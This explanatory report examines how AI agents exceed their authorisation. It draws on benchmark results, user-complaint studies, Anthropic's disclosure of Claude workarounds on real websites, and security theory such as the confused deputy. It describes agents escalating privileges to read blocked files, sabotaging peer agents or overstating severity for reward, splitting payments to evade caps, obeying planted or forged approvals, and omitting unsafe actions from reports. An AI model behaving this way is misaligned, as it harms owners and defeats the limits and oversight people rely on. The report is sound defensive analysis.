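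A related weakness is that an agent receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's e-mail through the same channel, as text, and has to infer which carries authority. Attackers can exploit this by planting a message that directly orders a forbidden action, or one that imitates an approval so that the action appears permitted. A reviewing model has the same difficulty if the planted text reaches it or shapes the action it has to judge, as happened with the reviewer in ToolFence.

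### AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions. It starts from 44 real cases in which an agent did so, collected from social media, news reports, legal documents and research papers. It turns each case into a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that exceed the instruction. In one contract, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by explaining the fix, and it breaks the contract if it posts on the forum from the user's account.

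Language models then built a working scenario around each contract, with simulated services and files, and checked that an agent could complete the task without breaking the contract. The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. They left the forbidden action technically possible to measure the agent's behaviour rather than the strength of a barrier. A simulated user answered questions, but only if the agent asked.

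The benchmark's designers group its 14 kinds of pressure by where they arise. Many of these kinds also match one of the causes of failure above.

| Cause of failure | Pressures in the benchmark | Hypothetical version with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The rule drops out | A large volume of material blurs an early detail | The assistant reads 400 invoices and loses the limit |
| The model misreads it | A vague scope, or a phrase with two meanings | Two firms match "the printer people" |
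| The task outweighs it | The permitted route takes more steps than a shortcut | The bill is overdue and approval would take a day |
| Hostile text counters it | A planted command or a forged approval | An e-mail falsely announces a higher limit |

Four models attempted every task in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much text a model works through before acting. This made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. Rates by configuration ranged from 10.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% with GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same OpenAI harness.

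| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

More reasoning improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results, worsened Claude Sonnet 5's and left the average unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also varied by harness, with the model overstepping in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

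Zhang and colleagues compared situations using pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% when the pressure came from hostile text. An operator who defends only against attackers would therefore miss much of the problem, although a determined attacker might succeed more often than the benchmark's planted messages did. The rate did not clearly differ between forbidden actions that caused direct harm (17.9%) and those that did not (20.8%).

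Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. This may not mean that asking prevents violations, since a more cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. In 68% of the runs with both a question and a violation, the agent asked its first question only after the first violation.

Every scenario behind the 19.2% figure derives from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and most contain a deliberate temptation, so the figure doesn't show how often everyday tasks go wrong. However, graders counted only the violations listed in each contract, and runs stopped at 35 turns, so the benchmark would miss unlisted violations and any that emerge over days.

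### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. They count a run as drift if the agent goes beyond the data, tools, scope or period that the task allows. For example, a user asks for a follow-up e-mail and supplies the contact record. A compliant agent writes the e-mail from that record, while a drifting one also searches the private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

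A language model wrote these tasks from published add-ons for OpenClaw, not from real failures. Each task could be completed by permitted means but also offered at least five tempting shortcuts. Two test models each attempted every task four times. An automatic check passed a task only if at least one attempt made all the required tool calls and at least two of the eight attempts drifted. A critic model revised the tasks that failed, and people reviewed those that still did not pass. Cao and colleagues call the resulting 648 tasks a stress test, not an estimate of how common drift is in ordinary use.

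The tests covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. A program detected drift by comparing each tool call with a list of violations, and a language model judged whether the agent had done the task. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% |
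| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% |

Models that completed more tasks also tended to drift more, partly because an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. That can't explain why drift differed by 17 percentage points between two Qwen models that completed almost the same share of tasks. Drift was usually unnecessary, since for 86% of the tasks at least one run by some model finished the job without it. However, a person audited 20 of the tasks and found the intended permitted route sound in only 14, so some of the measured drift may reflect flaws in the tasks.

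Unnecessary access to data was the most common type of drift for almost every model. It tended to occur early, while agents gathered background, and agents usually expanded the task later. Drift was most frequent in office and productivity tasks (49.5% of runs) and least frequent in data and research tasks (32.1%).

The requests in this benchmark read like ordinary ones and don't list what is off limits, so the results measure how well a model infers a boundary rather than how well it obeys a stated one. That difference and the selection of tasks that had already produced drift may help explain why the rates are so much higher than in AuthorizationBench. In the Claude Code experiment described earlier, unrequested actions disappeared when the prompt stated the authorised scope.

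### From one action to a thousand

A failure rate that looks small for one action can be large for an agent that works all day. Suppose each action breaks a rule with probability p, independently of the others. Then an agent gets through n actions without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per action. The same arithmetic applies to agents that are 95% accurate at each step, an example that Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, mentioned to Goldman. Over 20 steps, such an agent has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake.

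Real errors are not independent. In the extreme case, all thousand actions succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on the same misread sentence. The chance of any violation is then only 0.1%, but if one action is a violation, all thousand are. The average number of violations is still np = 1, as with independent errors, but they occur all at once after long periods without any, rather than being spread out over time. An agent that has lost a rule through compaction is closer to this correlated pattern, since every later action carries the higher risk.

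In both benchmarks, the results of repeated attempts at the same task were strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in each configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one, but only 24.3% did. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57.1% of runs. If its four runs on each task had been independent, it would have drifted at least once on 97% of tasks, but it did so on 66.2%.

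The models fail repeatedly on some tasks and hardly ever on others. This makes testing more useful, because a few trials will usually expose a task that the agent handles badly. But an operator who has seen the agent process a thousand small invoices correctly still knows little about how it will handle its first invoice in a foreign currency.

A second guardrail also adds less protection if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. In a controlled study by Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, researchers slipped a dangerous command into each coding session, and the company's reviewing model caught 89% of them. If an agent attempts a forbidden action 1% of the time and a reviewer with the same 11% miss rate checks its actions, a forbidden action would get through about 0.11% of the time, provided the misses are unrelated to what caused the attempt. If whatever caused the attempt also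 causes the reviewer to miss it, the figure could be as high as 1%, the same as with no reviewer.

### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied user complaints, whereas benchmarks measure situations that researchers chose. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI tools. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts that described an agent failing to carry out a task as the user expected. These posts contained 6,623 failures, since one post can describe several.

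The researchers sorted the instances into 23 categories. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of them, took actions outside the intended scope in 7.5%, bypassed or disabled security controls in 1.3%, and handed work to sub-agents in ways the user had not authorised in 0.6%.

These percentages are shares of reported failures, not failure rates. They leave out successful tasks, and nobody knows how many tasks the users had given their agents. People are also more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one, and they can't report a failure they haven't noticed. Only 1.3% of the complaints concern security controls, but an operator can't infer from this that agents leave the controls alone 98.7% of the time.

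Mittal and colleagues checked this by surveying 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of failures and reported which ones they had encountered. Five of the 17 asked about bypassed security controls had experienced this failure. Across all categories, a failure's share of the Reddit reports had almost no correlation with how many participants had encountered it. The survey is small and most participants worked in software or research, so it doesn't give a failure rate either.

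### The case for relying on the model

Defenders of model-level guardrails reply that a model can handle situations nobody foresaw when writing the rules. An operator can write a rule against deleting a particular folder, but can't list every harmful thing an agent might do with the tools it needs for its work. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked the agent that had chosen an administrative role for a read-only task. It didn't need a rule about such roles, because it could compare the action with the request.

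The alternative to review by a model is often review by a tired person. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code. In its study with planted commands, people caught 13.6% of them, far fewer than the reviewing model did, and only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. An operator choosing between a person and a model therefore has good reason to prefer the model. But the comparison doesn't cover cases where a hard limit is possible, such as a cap on payments.

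The other argument is that models improve, while a badly written rule stays as it is until somebody fixes it. Anthropic expects its reviewer to become more secure as the models' judgement improves. Some evidence supports this argument. GPT-5.4 dropped fewer rules from its summaries than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, and Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions or agreed plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over 18 months. But that share may have fallen only because other complaints grew, and complaints about agents that run on without making progress did grow.

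More capable models are not reliably more restrained. In AuthorizationBench, the configurations that completed the most tasks overstepped about as much as the others, and in Cao and colleagues' tests, the most capable models drifted the most. Developers may have to train models to stay within scope as a separate skill.

Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, users may have responded by giving them larger and more complex tasks. If a new model commits half as many violations per action but its owner has it take twice as many actions, the expected number of violations stays the same.

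## A blocked action is not a blocked outcome

A limit can work every time and still fail to prevent what its owner was worried about. It blocks an action, such as a payment above $500, but the owner usually cares about an outcome, such as the company paying a large bill that nobody approved. An agent can often reach the same outcome through an action the limit doesn't cover.

Even a perfectly enforced rule prevents an unwanted outcome only if it forbids every action that would produce that outcome. Suppose the company wants to make sure that an $1,800 bill never gets paid without the manager's approval. The $500 cap forbids a single payment of $1,800, but it doesn't forbid a message asking the bookkeeper's assistant to pay the bill.

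An outcome can also result from several actions together. Four payments of $450 would settle the bill, although no single one would. The set A therefore has to include sequences of actions, and the rule has to forbid at least one step in every such sequence. The cap allows all four payments, so it doesn't block the outcome.

F can also be too large. A $600 payment that the manager has approved is in F but not in A, so the cap blocks it for no benefit. Operators who widen F to make sure it covers A usually block more of this legitimate work.

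### Deny lists and allow lists

An operator can define F with either a deny list, which forbids only the actions on it, or an allow list, which forbids every action not on it. An action that nobody thought of gets through a deny list but not an allow list.

Suppose the company wants to stop payments to fraudsters. A deny list of known fraudulent accounts will miss an account that a fraudster opened yesterday. An allow list of the company's 40 regular suppliers will block payments to that account, but it will also block the first payment to a new plumber.

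Whoever writes a deny list also has to think of every member of A and can't know when the search is complete. For an allow list, they only have to check that the permitted actions can't produce the outcome, alone or in combination, which is feasible for a handful of narrow operations. An allow list handles change better too. If somebody connects the assistant to a second payment service, an allow list blocks it by default, but a deny list permits it until someone notices and adds it.

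An allow list is still only as strict as its broadest entry. "Pay a listed supplier up to $500" covers a small set of actions, but "send e-mail" covers every request the assistant could make of anyone with an e-mail address. A strict list can also stop most of the work. When agents worked under ActGov's rules on kinds of tasks the rules had not been built for, they completed only 10% of the tasks.

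### From a cap to a running budget

Because a cap on each payment doesn't limit the total, the company also needs a running budget. Let c be the cap, B the budget for a period and S the amount already spent in it. The code allows a payment of x dollars only if

x ≤ c and S + x ≤ B,

and then adds x to S. Since S starts at zero and no allowed payment can take it above B, the total stays within the budget however many payments the agent proposes. With a cap of $500 and a weekly budget of $1,000, a week might go like this:

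| Day | Proposed payment | Already spent | Cap alone | Cap and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $180 | $0 | Allow | Allow |
| Tuesday | $450 | $180 | Allow | Allow |
| Wednesday | $400 | $630 | Allow | Deny, since the total would be $1,030 |
| Thursday | $300 | $630 | Allow | Allow, for a total of $930 |

The code would have allowed the $400 payment on Monday. Whether an action belongs to A can depend on what came before it, and no fixed list of actions can express that.

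A weekly budget of $1,000 that resets at midnight on Sunday permits $1,000 of spending late on Sunday evening and another $1,000 on Monday morning. A rolling budget, which counts the previous seven days at every payment, would block the second $1,000.

Each running total restricts only the outcome it measures. The weekly budget limits the company's loss, but it would let the assistant pay the $1,800 bill in four parts over two weeks. Preventing that requires a separate total for each bill and code that can reliably match payments to bills.

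Giving each agent a budget doesn't enforce a budget for the company, either. If the company wants to spend at most $1,500 a week and gives each of two assistants a budget of $1,000, both can spend $800 and stay within their limits while the company goes $100 over. *Permitted but Unauthorized* cites a general proof by Pandey and colleagues that authorising each action separately does not authorise their combined effect. Some violations exist only in the relation between actions, so they don't appear in any single agent's record. A monitor that checks each agent's record separately will either miss these violations or raise false alarms.

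### Why an agent may try another route

An employee who hears "You may not pay this" usually understands that somebody has made a decision. An agent receives the refusal as the result of a tool call, in the same form as "file not found" or "server busy". The model then works out its next step from the whole prompt, which still contains the unfinished task.

Most errors in ordinary work are obstacles the user wants the agent to overcome. If a file name is misspelled, a good assistant looks for the correctly spelled one. Training that rewards finished tasks makes this persistence more likely. A model that treats a refusal the same way will look for another route to the goal, without hostile intent and often without information about why the rule exists.

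Training can make this worse if it gives the model a reason to evade the check. When Anthropic added a classifier to its trial-and-error training environments, it modified the classifier so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

A more informative refusal might help, such as "Bills above $500 need the manager's approval; ask before doing anything else." This message makes clear that a rule, not a fault, blocked the payment, and it gives the model a permitted next step. But the message is only text in the prompt, so what the agent tries after the hard limit blocks the payment still depends on how the model behaves.

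### How agents respond to ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when something goes wrong and nobody is attacking them. They gave agents small tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data from a web page, and simulated one of seven errors. Four were plain faults: a missing file, missing software, a web page that no longer existed, or a page without the requested details. The other three were refusals. In two, the agent's account lacked permission to read a file, and in the third, a website rejected the agent's requests because it had sent too many.

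The experiment covered four harnesses and eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In 1,244 of 1,920 runs with an error (64.8%), the agent showed at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs averaged about two such behaviours. Jha and colleagues call this an accidental meltdown. Agents mentioned only about half of these unsafe behaviours in their final reports to the user.

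In one run, an agent could not open a file that contained a value the user wanted. It searched the machine and found that its account could take on administrator rights. It used those rights to print the running system's settings, which included the value and the researchers' own secret key for OpenAI's service. The agent gave the user the answer without opening the file. The file permission had worked, but it covered only one of the places where the value was stored.

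Another agent looked for a text file on a researcher's website. The file did not exist, so the agent collected every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One of them was a well-known set of AI safety test questions that included requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

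The results varied greatly with the type of error. GPT-5 accounted for almost half of the runs. In its 72 runs with a missing file, the researchers recorded 53 cases of agents reading local files outside the task. In its 72 runs with missing software, they recorded only six behaviours of any kind. In its 144 runs where the account lacked rights to a file, they recorded 66 cases of agents planning or trying to obtain higher rights. More than half of the GPT-5 runs used the missing web page, so a different mix of errors would have produced a different overall rate.

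Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with a meltdown were longer on average than other runs with errors. This fits the explanation that agents get into trouble while looking for a way around the error, although longer runs also give more chances for something to go wrong. Greater reasoning effort did not reduce meltdowns. Five of the 13 kinds of behaviour became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, mostly those that take technical skill, such as getting around a website's restrictions.

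A language model labelled the behaviours, and human experts who checked 260 of them agreed with 96.5% of its labels and 89.2% of its severity ratings. But the categories are broad and include unsupported claims in a final report and unsafe advice to the user. The researchers also gave agents in two of the harnesses full access to files and commands, and left administrator rights available without a password, which some users might take as permission to use them. The 64.8% is good evidence that agents often respond to a failure by doing more than the task called for, but for these reasons it doesn't measure how often they get around prohibitions.

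### Two agents with access to each other's work

In the experiments of *Permitted but Unauthorized*, by contrast, each agent received a written record of the resources assigned to it. Two agents running the same model shared a system, and the software allowed each to act on the other's resources as well as its own. The study counts a crossing when an agent changes something that belongs to its peer, and a program detects crossings from the logs without using a model.

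One environment simulated a system for releasing software. Each agent had a pipeline (a series of automated jobs) to finish by round 12, and the two agents competed for the same machines. An agent could cancel its peer's jobs, which reduced the peer's score from 100 to 0. The other environment simulated a security team's queue. Each agent had one incident to resolve before a deadline and needed a slot that only one agent could hold at a time.

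The main experiment took place in the release environment and varied three factors:

- **Reward.** An agent's reward was either its own score, Sᵢ, or a competitive reward of 50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/2, where Sⱼ is the peer's score.
- **Listing.** The agent's list of possible actions either included the action against the peer or left it out. The tool that could carry out the action was available in both cases.
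- **Payoff.** The prompt either stated the consequence of that action or didn't.

Under the competitive reward, an agent whose own release fails gets 0 if its peer succeeds, but 50 if it makes the peer fail too. Nobody told the agents to interfere with each other, and no attacker was involved.

The study covered eight models. Three of them, chosen because their reasoning was readable, were tested on all eight combinations of the factors, with 52 episodes for each. The table gives the number of episodes with a crossing.

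| Reward | Action against the peer | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Unlisted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Unlisted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The rows for unlisted actions combine the conditions with and without a stated payoff, and none of their 624 episodes had a crossing. Permissions were the same throughout. The way the prompt presented the action, together with the reward, changed the agents' behaviour. Competition alone had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5, while stating the payoff increased crossings in all three models.

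The agents' reasoning suggests that they were pursuing a score and not trying to do harm for its own sake. In 88% of 396 crossings in the release environment, the agent cited the reward formula or its standing relative to the peer in its reasoning. In an early version of the security queue, 43 of 44 crossings came from an agent that was waiting for the slot.

Despite the zeros, leaving a dangerous action off the list is not enough, because the tool still worked and nothing prevented an agent from using it. In a smaller trial in the security queue, with ten episodes per condition, the study's table of results shows that GLM-5 crossed once even though the action was unlisted, but the accompanying text does not report this crossing. GLM-5 also returned empty text in about three in ten calls in some unlisted conditions, so its zeros there partly reflect a failure to respond.

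Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not cross in any of 100 episodes. In the security queue, with the action listed and its effect stated, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine of ten episodes, and the newer models in none. However, a model that crosses as much as 26% of the time could still show no crossings in ten episodes. The action was also unlisted in 20 of the 100 episodes, and even the older models hardly ever crossed in that condition. Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested.

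The newer models' stated reasons for declining were mostly harm and fairness. Only about 28% concerned who owned the resource or what the agent's assignment covered. A model that declines for those reasons might still cross a boundary when it identifies no harm in doing so, for instance by changing a colleague's settings in an attempt to help.

### Harm through a permitted action

The study then tested two defences in a revised version of the security queue, where both agents could meet their deadlines if they played fairly. One was a reference monitor that refused any action on a resource not assigned to the caller. The other was a smaller model that judged each call before it ran. The table shows the number of episodes, out of 40, in which a crossing occurred and the number in which the peer missed its deadline.

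| Defence | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 crossings, 0 missed | 27 crossings, 15 missed | 24 crossings, 14 missed |
| Monitor | 0 crossings, 0 missed | 0 crossings, 0 missed | 0 crossings, 0 missed |
| Judge | 0 crossings, 0 missed | 0 crossings, 1 missed | 0 crossings, 0 missed |

The monitor's zeros were guaranteed, because it refuses exactly the actions that count as crossings. The drop in missed deadlines is more informative, because it shows that blocking the crossings prevented most of the harm. With the monitor, both agents finished in every episode. The judge also stopped every crossing and wrongly blocked nothing under the study's main definition, but it required 10 to 30 extra model calls per episode.

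The one missed deadline under the judge happened because an agent overstated the severity of its own incident. The queue gave the slot to the incident with the highest severity, and each agent could set the severity of its own, so an agent could overstate it and take the slot from its peer without touching the peer's incident. Agents did this in five episodes with a defence in place, and neither defence stopped them. In the terms used above, F contained every action on the peer's incident, but A also contained a false statement about the agent's own.

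A single missed deadline in 240 defended episodes is a small effect, and the researcher built the environment so that this route would exist. The experiment therefore shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. Real systems may have many more such routes, or fewer. The study used only two agents and an unusually clear division of work. In the release environment, the agent that started behind never finished its own release in 1,247 episodes. A legitimate way to succeed existed in simulation, but none of these agents found it, so interfering with the peer may have been the only way they could improve their reward.

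To block the false severity, a check would have to compare it with facts about the incident that don't come from the agent. Similarly, if the invoice assistant records the $1,800 repair as four separate jobs, checking the total per bill will work only if the code can read the supplier's invoice.

The judge also made the opposite error in a small demonstration. It blocked an action that would have helped the peer, because the call named the peer's incident. Both defences checked which resource a call named but not what the call would do.

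### Claude's workarounds on real websites

Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites and servers:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form that the model should not have submitted
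- reaching data that a site had restricted with an access token or a fee
- using outside web services to get around limits in the model's own tool for fetching pages

Anthropic classes most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. This matches the account of errors and refusals above. For example, when the fee blocked one way of getting the data, the model found another.

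In the best-known case, by contrast, the model had no barrier to get around. Anderson (2026) reports in the Associated Press story *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Philadelphia police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the website's records. Nothing had stopped the model from submitting it, but it had been marked as spam and so was never forwarded to investigators.

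Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it reported in July and September. It withheld the names of most of the organisations involved and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company also did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The disclosure confirms that Claude models work around restrictions on real sites, but it gives no rate to compare with the experiments.

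Most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July. It started with security tests and later expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review was still going on in October, when Anthropic was also examining its own everyday use of Claude and its model training environments.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and says its new monitoring software blocked every case in the report. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the software would block workarounds nobody has found yet. Rijo reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the monitoring is reliable. Without a connection, a model can't reach an outside website by any route, including routes no one has thought to forbid. Until then, Anthropic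 can't run tests that need the live web.

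## Permission and reach: what an agent can bring about through others

A spending limit usually leaves an agent free to send messages, and a message can lead someone else to spend the money. To know what the limit prevents, an owner therefore has to consider the agent's reach, meaning everything it can bring about, including through other people and systems. The office assistant has permission to pay bills up to $500. If the bookkeeping firm's assistant would pay an $1,800 bill on request, that payment is within the office assistant's reach but not its permission.

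Security researchers distinguished permission from authority long before language-model agents existed. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro define a program's permission as the actions it may perform on things it can access directly. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a certain file but Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file but not the permission, and nobody has broken the system's rules.

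The word "authority" can mislead here because it suggests that somebody has approved the effect. Security writers also use it in other ways. For example, *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses it for any ability to access a resource.

The computer scientist Alan Karp gives an example in *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of these terms. Only a web server and its administrator have permission to read the file that contains a site's home page, but the server shows the file's contents to every visitor, so reading it is within every visitor's reach. Someone who checked only the permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

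Karp adds that a program's authority can change while its permission stays the same, because authority depends on how other programs respond to its requests. If the bookkeeping firm switches to a new model that accepts requests the old one refused, the office assistant's authority grows even though nobody at the company has changed a setting. The company may not even know about the new model.

This makes reach harder to establish than permission. Miller and Shapiro describe a cautious method that uses only the permissions. An analyst traces who can contact whom and assumes that every program passes on whatever it can. If no path leads from the office assistant to a large payment, we can be confident that the assistant cannot cause one. If a path exists, the assistant might be able to, and a better answer requires knowing how the programs along the path behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited*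 (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority, including bounds that take behaviour into account.

An inspector can often read an ordinary program's code and tell whether it will carry out a request. With a language model, the answer is a probability. If an agent can ask 20 other assistants, and each has an independent 10% chance of accepting an improper request, there is about an 88% chance that at least one accepts.

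### The confused deputy

Alice chose to send Bob his copy, but a program can also use its permission for somebody else by mistake. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in its home directory so that it could save statistics about its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had a licence to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing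 records.

The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose. A system that uses its own permission on behalf of a requester who lacks it is now called a confused deputy, after the title of Hardy's paper.

The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to its home directory, but some users may be entitled to put files there. It could keep a deny list with the billing file on it, but the list would also need every other sensitive file in the directory, including new ones. Tymshare let the compiler specify whether it was using its own permission or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two choices, and the company also had kinds of permission other than file access.

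Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having permissions from two sources and being unable to keep them apart. He proposes using a capability in the original sense, a reference that both identifies a thing and permits access to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not direct the output there. Similarly, suppose the bookkeeper's assistant could pay a forwarded bill only with a permission attached to the request. The office assistant could attach one for at most $500, so the $1,800 payment would fail.

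Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for permission that takes effect without the program selecting it, like a door that opens by itself for the right person. If permissions work like keys instead, a program can choose the one meant for each purpose, but it doesn't have to. If it tries every key until one fits, it can still use a permission meant for another purpose.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the idea into a formal condition. Let R be the set of permitted connections, so that (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a target at a user's request and

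(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it runs the query. In the invoice example, the office assistant is in the employee's position, the bookkeeper's assistant is in the agent's, and the request is for a payment above $500.

The condition alone covers too much, since a web server is also supposed to read files that its visitors can't open. Siu and colleagues add that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions instead of its own, but whether it should have depends on what the owner intended. In the *Permity* discussion, Mark Miller classes the confused deputy as a case in which a program has more authority than somebody meant it to have. On that view, the personnel agent is a confused deputy because the employer meant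 to keep salaries private, whereas the web server's owner meant to publish the page.

### How the outcome can occur while the limit holds

Four premises support the argument that a second agent (B) can bring about an outcome that a limit blocks for the first agent (A).

1. The limit binds only calls made by A.
2. A can communicate with B.
3. B has permission to produce the outcome.
4. B accepts A's request.

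The outcome can therefore occur with the limit intact. A doesn't need B's credential, neither agent needs to be malicious, and B may even have followed its own instructions correctly. This argument shows only that the outcome is possible. Finding out how often it happens requires reported incidents and experiments. An owner can block this route by making any one of the premises false, but each way of doing so has a drawback.

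### The cost of cutting the channel

The most direct way to make premise 2 false is to prevent A from contacting B. Miller and colleagues explain that in the systems they favour, a permission can travel only along an existing connection, so Alice can't pass anything to Bob if no path leads from her to him. The same applies to requests, but the owner has to consider every path. If the office assistant can't write to the bookkeeping firm but can write to a shared mailbox that the firm reads, its requests can still reach the firm.

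Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) defines the problem as letting a customer run somebody else's program on confidential data while making sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information.

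Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can leave data in storage that the program's owner can read later. It can hide data in something it legitimately sends, such as the bill for its services. It can also signal through a side effect, such as how heavily it loads the machine. His less drastic rule allows a confined program to call others, provided that each one is either trusted or confined too. The operating system has to be trusted, and its designers have to find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

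Blocking the side effects may mean deliberately slowing the program down. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close the other two kinds of channel with little overhead, but that blocking the side effects seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

Stopping a request should be easier than stopping a leak. In Lampson's problem, the program's owner knows where to look for a hidden signal, but the bookkeeper's assistant doesn't check the load on the company's computers for a message about an unpaid bill. Blocking ordinary messages would therefore prevent most requests, unless the two agents had agreed on a hidden signal in advance.

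An office assistant needs to send ordinary messages to do its work. If it can't write to anyone, it can't ask the repair firm about a missing invoice number or tell the manager that a bill is overdue. A list of permitted recipients is less restrictive than total isolation, but everyone on the list can forward a message. Total isolation suits agents that can work alone, such as one that sorts a folder of old invoices. Anthropic accepted a similar loss of function when it switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations.

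### Changing the second agent or the resource

The company could make premise 3 false by narrowing B's permission. It could ask the bank to let the bookkeeping firm's login pay only the landlord and the payroll service. The bank would then reject the printer payment whatever the firm's assistant decided. But the company would have to do the same for every other person and program that can pay from the account, and a bookkeeper who also pays occasional suppliers couldn't work with such a short list.

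The company also can't narrow permissions it doesn't control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and no organisation can change another's agents on its own. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A single organisation has fewer controls available in each setting than in the one before.

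B could instead check who is asking, which would make premise 4 false for improper requests. For example, B could do only what the requester is itself permitted to do. The office assistant may not pay $1,800, so B would refuse. But B would need to know about the $500 limit, which is recorded in the company's harness and on its payment card. This rule would also prevent useful help if B applied it to every request, since people often ask others to do something because they lack permission to do it themselves.

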